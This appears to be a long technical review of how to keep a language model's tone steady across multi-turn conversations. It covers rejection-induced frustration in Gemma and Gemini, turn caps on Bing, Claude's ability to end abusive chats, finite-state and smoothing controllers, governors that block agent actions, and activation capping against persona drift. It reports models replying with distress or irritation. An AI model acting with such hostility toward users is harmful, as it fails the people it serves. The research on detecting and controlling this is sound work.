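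The other five models (Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2) each reached high frustration in less than 1% of cases. This is strong evidence that language models do not generally become distressed when users reject them. Sharma likewise found that, without a controller, GPT-5.5 was nearly calm under provocation. Soligo and colleagues tested no Gemini model later than 2.5, so their results don't show whether Google has since fixed the problem. They do mention an anecdote about a later model, from a November 2025 Google report in which Gemini 3 Pro used a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated.

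When the researchers replaced each rejection with "Continue" or "Okay", the average score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7 even though the model was still stuck, so the number of turns was not the cause.

### The model's own replies feed the problem

Most of the escalation depended on the model receiving its own earlier frustrated replies as input, rather than on the rejections alone. In another version of the experiment, Soligo and colleagues kept the rejections but replaced all of the model's earlier replies with a note that they had been omitted. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies to the puzzles were highly frustrated, compared with about 80% when the model received its earlier replies as usual.

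The transcript can make one lapse lead to another, which is a problem for the idea that it makes a controller's record redundant. A developer could interrupt this loop with a program that removes bad replies from the history, without keeping any emotional score. Removing them would also remove the model's record of which solutions it had already tried.

Model behaviour can also degrade over a conversation when the user isn't hostile. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every fifteen minutes. Fifteen models averaged 90% when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when it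 arrived in pieces. When the same pieces were listed in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the drop came mostly from spreading the instruction over several turns.

Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the loss to premature answers. A model guesses at the missing details, proposes a full solution, and then relies too heavily on it when later messages show that the guess was wrong. The models' best runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A developer who tests a system prompt two or three times could easily see only good runs. Even at temperature zero, the gap was around 30 points.

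Repeating everything the user had said so far at every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 65.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.4% to 61.8%. The transcript already contained every repeated word, so the gain is a fairly clean example of redundant text improving a model's replies. Both models still scored more than 20 points lower than they did with a single complete message.

The newest models in the experiment, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, so the problem may have shrunk since then. The two models that reasoned before answering were no better protected than the others.

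### Calming a model by training it

Soligo and colleagues tried to calm Gemma by adding a passage to its first prompt that described it as naturally calm and centred, and by ending each rejection with a reassuring line. In three-turn conversations, the average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2. But 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more, a higher rate than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families had without calming text. The fixed text helped a good deal, but not enough. Better wording might help more, though the problem persisted even with a reminder at every turn.

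They then trained the model on 280 calm replies from conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout. They deleted the reassuring text from the prompts and paired each calm reply with a frustrated reply to the same kind of puzzle. One pass through the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the calm reply in each pair more likely and the frustrated one less likely, reduced the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%.

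The improvement extended beyond the puzzles to ordinary questions, aggressive and sarcastic users, and longer conversations. The model's scores on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding didn't drop. In a separate test with dismissals and threats improvised by another AI system, the trained Gemma replied about as calmly as Llama-70B and Qwen-32B. Training the model only to imitate 650 calm replies had failed, and one variant made it slightly worse.

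This remedy has no controller to track the user or change the prompt. The calming effect of the extra text is instead trained into the weights. Only developers who can train the model can use it, which excludes most of those who use a model through an API. The result also comes from a single model whose behaviour was unusually bad to begin with.

Training seems to have caused the problem. Soligo and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which have learned from text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally prone to distress. Assistant training made Gemma more prone to it and the other two less.

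It is hard to predict which training data will have such an effect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small, ordinary-looking datasets that change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. Of the 6,575 datasets found, 1,279 made a model more likely to lose its composure when a user was hostile, either by despairing and apologising or by becoming angry, sarcastic or insulting. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

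Machine learning researchers read a sample of the datasets that covered all eight behaviours in the collection. They named an effect correctly in 63% of trials, against 50% expected from guessing. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%.

The figure of 1,279 doesn't show that such data is common in practice, because the researchers were searching for it. Each dataset has only about 150 examples, the main test model was the small Qwen3-1.7B, and the hostile prompts were single messages. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again. However, most of the datasets also had their effect on five other models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. A developer whose provider updates the model should therefore test its composure again, even if the system prompt hasn't changed. The developer should also retest any controller, because its postures are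 instructions too, and the new model may follow them differently.

### Hostility that spreads and coldness that lasts

Li and colleagues come closest to showing that a model picks up the user's manner. In a side experiment, they checked whether the agent had begun to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which it had never received. One such prompt was "You are very happy! Always respond with lots of joy." Over eight rounds, the agent's behaviour increasingly matched the other chatbot's instruction. But the result is an average over many kinds of instruction, including languages and answer formats, so it doesn't establish that the agent picks up tone in particular, let alone a hostile tone.

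There is only anecdotal evidence that models turn hostile because their users are hostile, and some evidence points the other way. Soligo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models given negative emotional text tended to move it towards neutral, with Gemma preserving the most negativity. Some models have replied irritably. After a run of rejections, Grok 4.1 told a user to "Drop the pretense and explain what you mean, or we're at an impasse", and Gemini Flash said it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong". However, the researchers picked both replies out of thousands as extreme examples.

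Soligo and colleagues tested whether models could recover partway through an outburst. They took replies that scored 7 or more for frustration, cut off the last 200 tokens, reworded the rest, and had several models continue from there. Even the preference-trained Gemma produced highly frustrated text in 38% of its continuations, and no model recovered consistently. The simulated users never apologised, so the study doesn't show whether a model stays defensive after an apology.

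The 38% probably overstates the difficulty of the fifth message in the refund quarrel, because a model that has just read "I'm sorry, that was unfair" has more reason to change course than one finishing its own half-written outburst. The difficulty may also depend heavily on the model's four earlier replies. If they were restrained, the model has little to recover from.

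## Turn counters, scheduled reminders and switches between modes

If a model's behaviour gets worse as a conversation goes on, the crudest remedy is to end the conversation after a set number of turns. A program that does this only has to store the number of turns so far. Other simple controllers store a little more, such as which of a few modes the model is in.

### Microsoft's limit on Bing chats

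In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chat mode for its search engine, Bing. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its designed tone. Microsoft suspected that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The company gave no data on tone and said that this took a lot of prompting, but developers rarely report that their own models picked up users' manner.

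Shortly afterwards, in another post under the same title, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. When a chat reached the cap, Bing asked the user to start a new topic, and the program cleared the context. Microsoft justified the cap by saying that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the session limit to six turns, then added a counter and stoplights under each reply to show users when a reset was coming. According to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*, a later update allowed 10 turns per conversation and 120 per day.

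This controller only counts turns, like a program that repeats the system prompt every five turns, so it ends a polite student's conversation at the same turn as an abusive customer's. The refund customer's apology would have been his fifth and last turn, and he would have had to continue his appeal in a new session with no record of the refund, the quarrel or the apology.

The count itself is redundant, but the program can also delete the transcript, which a system prompt cannot do. Deletion may well help, because most of the escalation that Soligo and colleagues found in Gemma depended on the model receiving its own earlier frustrated replies. But Microsoft's posts don't compare capped and uncapped chats, and in the same weeks the company was also changing how Bing replied, including behaviour that had made its answers seem "defensive or adversarial". The history therefore doesn't show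 how much the counter achieved.

### Repeating an instruction on a schedule

A less drastic program keeps the conversation going and repeats an instruction every few turns. Dongre and colleagues found that restating the goal twice improved a judge's scores, but they compared reminders only with no reminders. A developer also needs to know whether reminders work better than a well-chosen instruction given once at the start.

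*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues listed at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared three policies: grounding the model periodically, framing it once with a safety persona, and not intervening. The study dealt with unsupported belief rather than hostility. Over a long chat, a model may accept a premise for which the user has given no evidence, and then build on it. The researchers used nine synthetic users designed as stress tests. Each had a 12-turn conversation under each policy, for a total of 27 conversations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 then judged each conversation as a whole on a scale from −1 to 4, where a higher score meant that the assistant had endorsed the unsupported belief more strongly.

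Periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower on average than no intervention, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.73. Periodic grounding and the one-time framing differed by 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18, so the one-time framing must also have scored about half a point below no intervention.

The p-value for the main result is 0.0078, or $4/512$, which is what the test gives when grounding fails to lower the score for exactly one of the nine personas. The test takes the nine differences between grounding and no intervention, flips their signs in all $2^9 = 512$ possible ways, and counts how many of these patterns give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. If grounding had lowered the score for all nine personas, only the real pattern and its mirror image would have counted, giving $2/512 = 0.0039$.

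An improvement in eight personas out of nine is unlikely to be luck, so nine personas are enough to show that grounding had an effect in this set-up. They can't show how large the effect would be for real users, because the personas are synthetic and real users may respond differently. Intervals calculated from nine values also tend to be too narrow.

The comparison between periodic grounding and the one-time framing is harder to interpret. The best estimate is that the one-time framing achieved nearly all of the benefit, but the interval is also consistent with repetition adding up to 0.2 points, more than a third of the total. The interventions may also have differed in content, since one "grounds" the model and the other gives it a persona. If so, the study didn't vary repetition alone.

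Liu and colleagues removed the interventions from the text before judging, but a classifier could still identify the policy from the assistant's style in 55.6% of cases, against 33.3% by chance, so the judges could have picked up the same clues. Liu and colleagues claim only lower automated scores in a synthetic group, and do not claim readiness for clinical or commercial use. The conference also lists the same abstract under the title *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, but this second listing is not a replication.

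### Ending a conversation after persistent abuse

Unlike a schedule, a switch can depend on what the user has done. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this as a last resort, for when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and no productive exchange seems possible. Claude may also end a chat if the user asks. Anthropic tells the model not to end a conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

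Anthropic developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare, though it says it is highly uncertain whether they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could. It did this, and showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress, mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals.

Once Claude has ended a conversation, the user can't send anything more in it. He can start a new chat immediately, though, or edit one of his earlier messages and continue from there in a new branch. If Claude had ended the refund quarrel after the fourth message, the customer could have apologised only in one of these roundabout ways. (The train company's own assistant wouldn't have had the feature, because Anthropic built it for its consumer products.)

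The rule depends on history, because a first insult and an insult after several failed redirections call for different actions. In Anthropic's account, Claude makes the decision from the transcript under a standing instruction, without an outside program counting the abuse, and the chat software only enforces the result. This is a partial counterexample to the idea that a fixed prompt can't produce history-dependent behaviour, partial because Anthropic has published no figures on how consistently the model applies the rule. When a reporter tried to provoke Claude for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, it kept chatting, but one informal attempt is weak evidence about a feature meant for extreme cases.

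Anthropic has since changed the instruction several times. In November 2025, it added a passage to the prompts of its 4.5 models, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), telling Claude that it need not apologise to a needlessly insulting person and "can insist on kindness and dignity". The later prompt for Claude Fable 5 told the model to stay polite under abuse, and allowed it to end the conversation after giving one warning. This rule is a state machine with three states: not yet warned, warned and ended. The warning is a message in the transcript, so the model can tell whether it has given one without a separate record.

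Willison reports that the prompt for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, dropped this passage and no longer encourages Claude to end abusive conversations. This doesn't mean Anthropic removed Claude's ability to end them. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of each current model's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other versions may contain the missing guidance. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 in November, so the Fable 5.1 prompt is no longer the most recent.

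### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller is always in one of a small number of states. A transition rule picks the next state based on the current one and the latest observation. Each state has a text that the program gives to the model. The thermostat is a finite-state controller with two states, but it switches a heater on or off instead of giving text to a model.

For the refund assistant, a developer might use three states and an appraiser that labels each message as hostile, neutral or an apology. The last three columns give the next state.

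| Current state | Text added for the model | After a hostile message | After a neutral one | After an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | Firm | Normal | Normal |
| Firm | "Give the rule in two sentences. Do not respond to insults." | Firm | Firm | Repair |
| Repair | "Accept the apology briefly, then help in full." | Firm | Normal | Repair |

The customer's contemptuous first message moves the controller to Firm. If the appraiser then labels "Wrong. Try again." as neutral, the controller stays in Firm, whereas a memoryless one would go back to normal. It remains in Firm through the accusation and the insult, and the apology moves it to Repair. If a different customer opens with "Sorry to bother you", the controller stays in Normal, so the reply doesn't puzzle them by accepting an apology when they have done nothing wrong.

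The table also lets the controller leave Firm only after an apology, which is an easy mistake to make. A customer who stops insulting the model but never apologises will still get two-sentence answers to reasonable questions an hour later. The developer could fix this by letting the controller leave Firm after three neutral messages in a row, though it would then have to store a count. She could also write the whole table into a fixed system prompt and leave the model to follow it.

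### A patient with 25 personalities

In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) built a much more elaborate finite-state controller for medical training. Their model plays a difficult patient so that users can practise calming one down. It should start out hostile and soften if the user treats it well, whereas a support assistant should stay steady throughout.

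The controller describes the patient on two axes that psychologists use for behaviour between people: agency, from submissive to dominant, and communion, from cold to warm. Each axis has five states, each with a short text. The text for one of the less dominant states, for example, instructs the model to be cautious, leave decisions to the other person and phrase its wishes tentatively. The program combines one text from each axis with a fixed description of the patient, which gives 25 possible personalities.

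A second pair of axes tracks the user. After each message, an appraiser scores the user's dominance and warmth, the program updates the user's states, and these in turn influence the patient's. The patient's next state on each axis is a random draw from the probabilities

$$\delta = w_c\,\mathcal{N}(s_c;\sigma^2) + w_q P_q + w_d\,\mathcal{N}(s_d;\sigma^2) + w_o P_o$$

Here $s_c$ is the current state and $s_d$ the default state. Each $\mathcal{N}$ spreads its weight around one of these states, and $\sigma$ sets how widely. $P_q$ is a running record of earlier probabilities, and $P_o$ is the user's influence. The four weights add up to 1. For the patient, Pielage and colleagues chose 0.5 for the current state, 0.1 for the default and 0.1 for the user, which leaves 0.3 for the running record. They set $\sigma$ to 0.1, so nearly all the weight falls on the state itself.

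Suppose the patient starts in the coldest state, which is also its default, and the program rates the user as completely warm at every turn. The chance of jumping to the warmest state is 10% at the first turn. The user's warmth then enters the running record, and the chance rises to $0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 16\%$ at the second turn and eventually to 25%. But the default has the same weight as the user's warmth, so the chance of falling from the warmest state to the coldest also settles at 25%. In the long run, this patient would be cold about half the time, however kind the user was. That may be realistic in a patient, but a support assistant with the same weights would repeatedly become cold towards customers who had done nothing wrong.

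The appraiser was weak at scoring dominance. Pielage and colleagues compared several models' scores with the median rating of three experts on 109 German messages, using a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini, which they chose for the user study, matched the experts' dominance score exactly for 10% of messages with a short prompt and 7% with a longer one. Random guessing would match about 9%. The model did better on warmth, with exact matches for 23% and 29% of messages, and its warmth score was within one point 73% of the time with the longer prompt. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the error reflects how hard it is to score a message such as "Okay". Still, the average error on dominance was over 2.6 points, which is more than the width of one of the five states.

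In the study, 40 people talked to a virtual patient who wanted an appointment and began as dominant and uncooperative. Most users were friendly, and the patient's warmth state gradually rose, while its dominance fell more slowly. In conversations of more than 15 turns, the patient sometimes jumped back to its dominant default when frustrated users became more forceful, although the theory behind the design predicts that it would yield. Pielage and colleagues attributed this to the random transitions.

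The published curves plot the states stored by the program, which the formula is designed to move towards a warm user, so they don't establish that readers would have found the patient's replies warmer. The study also didn't compare this patient with one given a fixed prompt such as "start out hostile and soften if you are treated kindly". It therefore shows that such a controller can run for dozens of turns with real people, but not whether the controller is needed.

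### When the controller causes the failure

The customer trapped in Firm shows how a record can do harm. In *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, Ziegler (2026) studied a more serious version, in which a controller's own interventions cause errors and its memory then makes them persist. Ziegler uses "governor" to mean a controller that can block an agent's actions as well as influence them.

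The agent's task is to find a file in a small workspace and summarise it, but its instructions contain a false lead, such as the wrong folder or file name. At each step it can propose to read a file, list a directory or give its final answer. The governor has five states, each with an intensity $g$ that sets how strongly it discourages retries:

| State | When the governor enters it | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
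| Normal | at the start, before any trouble | 0 |
| Disturbed | a tool call has failed | 0.75 |
| Recovering | outcomes have repeated, or the agent has made progress after a failure | 0.85 |
| Stuck | the agent's executed actions keep producing the same outcome | 0.95 |
| Released | the agent has found the target content | 0.99 |

Ziegler then penalised intervention by making tool calls fail. Whenever the intensity rises by an amount $\Delta$, the experiment makes a tool call fail with probability $\min(1, \alpha\Delta^2)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The move from Normal to Disturbed is a rise of 0.75, so it causes a failure 56% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and every time at $\alpha = 2$. One version of the experiment replaced the call's result with a made-up error, and another corrupted the file path so that the call really did fail. The two versions gave almost identical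 results.

The failure may hit a correct action. The governor still records the failure, treats any retry as a repeated mistake and blocks it. A blocked action never runs, so it adds nothing to the record that would change the governor's next decision, and the agent can use up its remaining steps proposing the right action without carrying it out. Ziegler calls this a block storm.

As a remedy, Ziegler had the governor track a running rate $r$ of the failures it had caused. After each executed tool call, $r$ becomes $0.7r + 0.3$ if the governor caused a failure and $0.7r$ otherwise. The governor then intervenes with probability $1 - \min(1, kr)$, so a larger $k$ makes it intervene less often after failures it caused. One caused failure raises $r$ from 0 to 0.3. At $k = 3$, the chance of intervening at the next step falls to 10%, so the agent can very probably retry. If the retry succeeds,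 $r$ drops to 0.21 and the chance of intervening rises to 37%.

Ziegler tested two kinds of agent. The simpler one is a hand-coded program that picks actions at random with fixed weights, in a "persistent" version that clings to failed actions and an "impulsive" one that chooses more erratically. With 2,000 runs on each of eight tasks, they completed the following shares:

| Condition | Persistent | Impulsive |
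|---|---|---|
| No governor | 31% | 9% |
| Governor, interventions cost nothing | 88% | 51% |
| Governor, $\alpha = 2$ | 19% | 11% |
| Governor that backs off, $\alpha = 2$ | 40% | 10% |
| Governor that intervenes at random, about as often, $\alpha = 2$ | 30% | 8% |

The persistent agent did worse with a governor whose interventions were harmful than with no governor. Having the governor back off recovered some of the loss, but success stayed at less than half of what the agent achieved with a harmless governor. Backing off didn't help the impulsive agent, perhaps because that agent did so badly when left alone.

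The last row is the most useful for judging whether stored state matters. With the persistent agent, the governor that backed off intervened 46% of the time and the random one 45%, yet the random one did no better than having no governor. So intervening less often doesn't explain the gain, and the tracked rate $r$ seems to have made a difference. However, in the experiment the governor received information about which failures it had caused. A real controller would have to infer this, and Ziegler leaves open how it could.

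The other agent was the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in 576 runs on six tasks. With no penalty for intervening, it succeeded in 40 of 48 runs under every version of the governor. At $\alpha = 2$, it succeeded in 16 runs under the governor that never backed off, which blocked an average of 7.6 actions per run. With $k$ at 1.5, 3 and 6, it succeeded in 24, 36 and 34 runs. The two-run difference between $k = 3$ and $k = 6$ is too small to establish a best setting.

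Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On three tasks, successes rose from 1 in 24 to 23 in 24 at $k = 3$. On another, they fell from 8 in 8 to 5 in 8, even though the governor blocked fewer actions. A further task scored zero throughout, and Ziegler can't say whether Gemini's answers were wrong or just failed to match the expected wording. The Gemini experiment had no condition without a governor and none with random intervention, so it can't show that the backed-off governor was better than no governor.

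Ziegler built the harm into the experiment, so the results show what would happen if a governor caused such failures, not that governors commonly do. Simpler remedies, such as allowing a few retries or letting old failures expire, might work as well, and Ziegler recommends testing them.

A chat controller could get into a similar loop. Suppose a firm posture produces a curt reply, the reply annoys the customer, and his next message is hostile enough to keep the controller in the firm state. The controller would then prolong the quarrel it was supposed to manage. Sharma's posture-switching experiment couldn't have detected such a loop because its hostile messages came from a fixed script.

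### A regulator in the prisoner's dilemma

Ziegler's random governor is the sort of control that Gerpe's *The Pro-Action Operator* leaves to later studies. Gerpe attached language models from three providers to a regulator made of six connected subsystems that work like thermostats. The program writes the regulator's readings into the prompt but doesn't tell the model what to do about them. The models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma in a benchmark of 920 cells. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

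With the full regulator, the models' willingness to cooperate depended on the opponent, and differed most clearly between reciprocal opponents and one called Grim. Grim cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. It is a two-state machine that can't return to its first state, just as a conversation can't resume after the model has ended it. A model given only the list of earlier moves might also have treated these opponents differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the regulator's state. Gerpe claims only that the coupling is feasible. It remains open whether the architecture is necessary, whether the wording of the readings influenced the models by itself, and whether the regulator improves payoffs.

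*Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) compares each biologically inspired mechanism, including one that detects when an agent has stopped making progress, with a simple non-biological alternative and with a version that lacks the key part. A chat controller could be tested the same way, by comparing it with a plain fixed instruction and with a version whose memory is switched off.

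### Limiting activations without storing anything

Some developers can keep a model's behaviour stable over a long conversation without a record. *The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu and colleagues (2026), identifies a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character. The researchers found that models drifted away from that character in some conversations, especially with emotionally vulnerable users or when users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. Keeping the activations within a fixed range along this direction made their behaviour more stable.

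If $h$ is the list of activations at one point in the model, $v$ is the assistant direction (with length 1) and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted value, a limit of this kind replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - h \cdot v)\,v$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and the activations measure 6 along the direction, nothing changes. If they measure 2, the program adds 3. This limit is memoryless, like the activation ceiling described earlier.

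This weakens the case for a stored record, since drift over many turns doesn't by itself mean that the controller has to remember them. But the conversations that caused drift there were emotional or philosophical, and a limit that works in them might not help with a contemptuous customer. The limit also holds the model near one character, but the refund assistant has to change its manner between the insult and the apology, and a fixed limit would leave that change to the model. And the train company couldn't apply such a limit if it used the model only through a provider's ordinary interface, which accepts text and settings but gives no access to the activations.

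## Controllers that smooth an emotional score over turns

The averaging rule in the refund quarrel gave half the weight to the newest message and half to everything before it. A rule like this treats hostility as a kind of mood, which one message can shift but only several can reverse. In work from January 2026, Subaharan gives a language model such a mood and compares several equations for updating it. Researchers who build negotiating agents have also given models emotions that change from turn to turn, and some have measured whether this improves the conversations.

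### From a word list to a line in the prompt

At each turn, Subaharan's program scores the latest text using a list of words with fixed emotional values. It then updates a stored state, with one number each for valence, arousal and dominance, and inserts the new state into the model's prompt before the model writes its next reply.

Subaharan describes the word list as a coarse measure. The apology in the refund quarrel contains "sorry", "unfair" and "awful", so a simple list could easily score it as more negative than "Wrong. Try again." Smoothing evens out random errors, but it can't correct a list that regularly scores apologies wrongly.

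The simpler update rule, already given above, is first-order, meaning that the next state depends on only one earlier state:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \alpha(s_t - a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is one of the stored numbers and $s_t$ is the current score. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the stored number moves a fifth of the way toward the current score each turn and never overshoots it. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of smoothing in a simulated crowd. About every three seconds, a language model generates a target valence and arousal for each character, and the program moves the character's state part of the way there.

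### Adding momentum

Subaharan's second-order rule also stores a velocity $v_t$, the amount by which the state changed last time:

$$v_{t+1} = m v_t + (1-m)(s_t - a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + v_{t+1}$$

The momentum $m$ lies between 0 and 1. A loaded shopping trolley behaves in a similar way, because it keeps rolling after you stop pushing and takes a while to reverse. Since $v_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$, the two equations combine into one:

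$$\begin{aligned} a_{t+1} &= a_t + m(a_t - a_{t-1}) + (1-m)(s_t - a_t)\\ &= 2m\,a_t - m\,a_{t-1} + (1-m)\,s_t \end{aligned}$$

To find out how the state moves when the score stays constant, look for deviations from that score that change by a factor $r$ at each turn. They have to satisfy $r^2 - 2mr + m = 0$, so

$$r = m \pm \sqrt{m^2 - m}$$

For any $m$ between 0 and 1, $m^2$ is smaller than $m$, so the square root is imaginary and the state oscillates around its new level before settling. Each turn multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt{m}$, and a full cycle takes $2\pi/\arccos\sqrt{m}$ turns. This is about 13.6 turns at $m = 0.8$ and 27.9 at $m = 0.95$, which is longer than Subaharan's whole test conversation.

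As an illustration, suppose the score is 0 for five turns, −0.6 on turns 6 to 13 while the user is hostile, and +0.6 from turn 14, when the user turns friendly. The state starts at 0, and each score affects the state at the following turn. These figures come from the equations alone and not from Subaharan's experiment:

| Turn | First-order, $\alpha = 1$ | First-order, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Momentum, $m = 0.8$ | Momentum, $m = 0.95$ |
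|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.60 | −0.22 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| 10 | −0.60 | −0.35 | −0.71 | −0.26 |
| 12 | −0.60 | −0.44 | −0.89 | −0.49 |
| 14 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −0.71 |
| 16 | +0.60 | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.72 |
| 18 | +0.60 | +0.15 | +0.93 | −0.47 |
| 20 | +0.60 | +0.31 | +1.30 | −0.04 |
| 22 | +0.60 | +0.42 | +1.06 | +0.47 |
| 24 | +0.60 | +0.48 | +0.59 | +0.96 |

At $m = 0.8$, the state reaches a low of about −0.89 at turn 12, although no message scored below −0.6. It turns positive at turn 16 and then climbs to 1.30, above the scale's maximum of +1, so a program using this rule would need to cap it. At $m = 0.95$, the state reaches its lowest point at turn 15, after the user has become friendly, and doesn't turn positive until turn 21. If a customer apologised at turn 14, the model's prompt would still describe a bad mood six turns later.

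### Steadiness and delay

Every smoothing rule makes the score steadier but slower to respond to changes. If the scores vary randomly and independently around a fixed level, the first-order rule multiplies their spread by $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. It also delays the score by an average of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ turns. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the spread falls to a third of its original size and the average delay is four turns. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the spread falls to 58% and the delay is one turn.

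Momentum steadies the state much less for the delay it adds. The same calculation gives a factor of $\sqrt{(1+m)/(1+3m)}$, which is 73% at $m = 0.8$ and 71% at $m = 0.95$, and never falls below 70.7%. Raising the momentum from 0.8 to 0.95 therefore removes almost none of the remaining random variation, but in the example it delays the return to a positive mood by five turns. Momentum does make the state change more gradually. At 0.8, the typical step from one turn to the next is about a quarter as large as in the raw scores, and at 0.95 it is about a ninth. But the first-order rule with $\alpha = 0.2$ cuts the steps to about a seventh and also keeps the state closer to its average.

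Momentum might still suit a companion or game character that is meant to have lasting moods. It seems to offer little benefit for the refund assistant, which should be steady during the abuse and open immediately after the apology.

### Subaharan's experiment

Subaharan tested the system on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. All conversations followed one 25-turn script, in which the user became hostile and later tried to make peace. There were four conditions with five runs each:

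| Condition | Runs in which the state recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| "First-order" | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Momentum, $m = 0.8$ | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Momentum, $m = 0.95$ | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

A system has hysteresis when its response to the current input also depends on earlier inputs, as the thermostat's does at 20 degrees. On a plot of stored mood against current score, hysteresis appears as a loop, because the mood falls along one path during the abuse and recovers along another. A larger number in the table means a wider loop.

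Subaharan concludes that a persistent state enables recovery, that moderate momentum keeps the mood stable without preventing recovery, and that too much momentum prevents recovery within the 25 turns. With too much momentum, the mood might still have recovered in a longer conversation. In every run that recovered, recovery began when the user started to make peace, so the state reacted to the change in tone and didn't anticipate it.

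### Whether the experiment tested smoothing

The published equations and settings weaken the first of these conclusions. Subaharan set $\alpha$ to 1 in the "first-order" condition, so that condition did no smoothing, as the $\alpha = 1$ column in the example shows. The two momentum conditions carried earlier scores forward, but no condition tested ordinary averaging.

The difference between 0 and 5 recoveries in the first two conditions therefore can't be due to smoothing. If the program had scored only the scripted messages, both conditions would have had the same series of scores, one turn apart. The difference most likely arose because the "first-order" condition fed the score back to the model and the stateless one did not. Telling a model about its mood may well change what it writes, but a memoryless controller could also give it that information.

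The hysteresis figures follow largely from the design. A score calculated afresh from the current text can't depend on how the conversation reached that text, so the stateless condition had to show zero hysteresis. A delay of one turn is enough to produce a loop, because the stored score at the first friendly message is still the score from the last hostile message. More momentum widens the loop by delaying the state further, as in the worked example, which contains no language model.

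Both measures describe the controller's own variable, and nobody judged whether the replies became warmer, fairer or more useful after the user made peace. The difference between zero out of five and five out of five is unlikely to be luck, but the five runs repeat one script, so they are weak evidence about other conversations.

Subaharan also argues that persistence and lag are hard to enforce reliably through prompting alone. That may be true, particularly for a small compressed model, but none of the conditions gave the model a fixed instruction such as "stay wary for a few turns after an insult, then soften". The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the record does anything a good system prompt couldn't.

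### What an emotion in the prompt does to behaviour

A mood in the prompt can help only if it changes what the model does. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that models' performance on tasks varied with arousal, dominance and, most of all, valence. Quality was generally best at moderate levels. This is another problem for a controller with momentum, because its overshoots push the state towards the extremes.

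A fixed emotion label can have very large effects even when the system keeps no record of emotion between turns. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had pairs of language models haggle over 350 consumer products. The system prompt gave each buyer and seller either no emotion or one of five, which stayed the same for the whole negotiation, along with a line of advice on how to behave and an instruction to show the emotion throughout.

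Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 15.33% for buyers with no emotion and 28.91% for happy buyers. No valid deal was possible in half of the negotiations because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost. The pattern was similar when the prompt named the emotion but left out the advice. Fearful buyers rarely agreed, but when they did, they got an average discount of 17.4%, compared with 10.1% for happy buyers.

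The five models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which are old, and newer models may take such a label less literally. Still, the result suggests that if a controller tells a support model that it feels angry because the customer has been angry, the model may become much less willing to agree to anything.

### A buyer with evolving emotions

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, let a buyer's emotion change during the negotiation. The program stores the buyer's current emotion, one of seven, and draws the next one at random from a table of probabilities:

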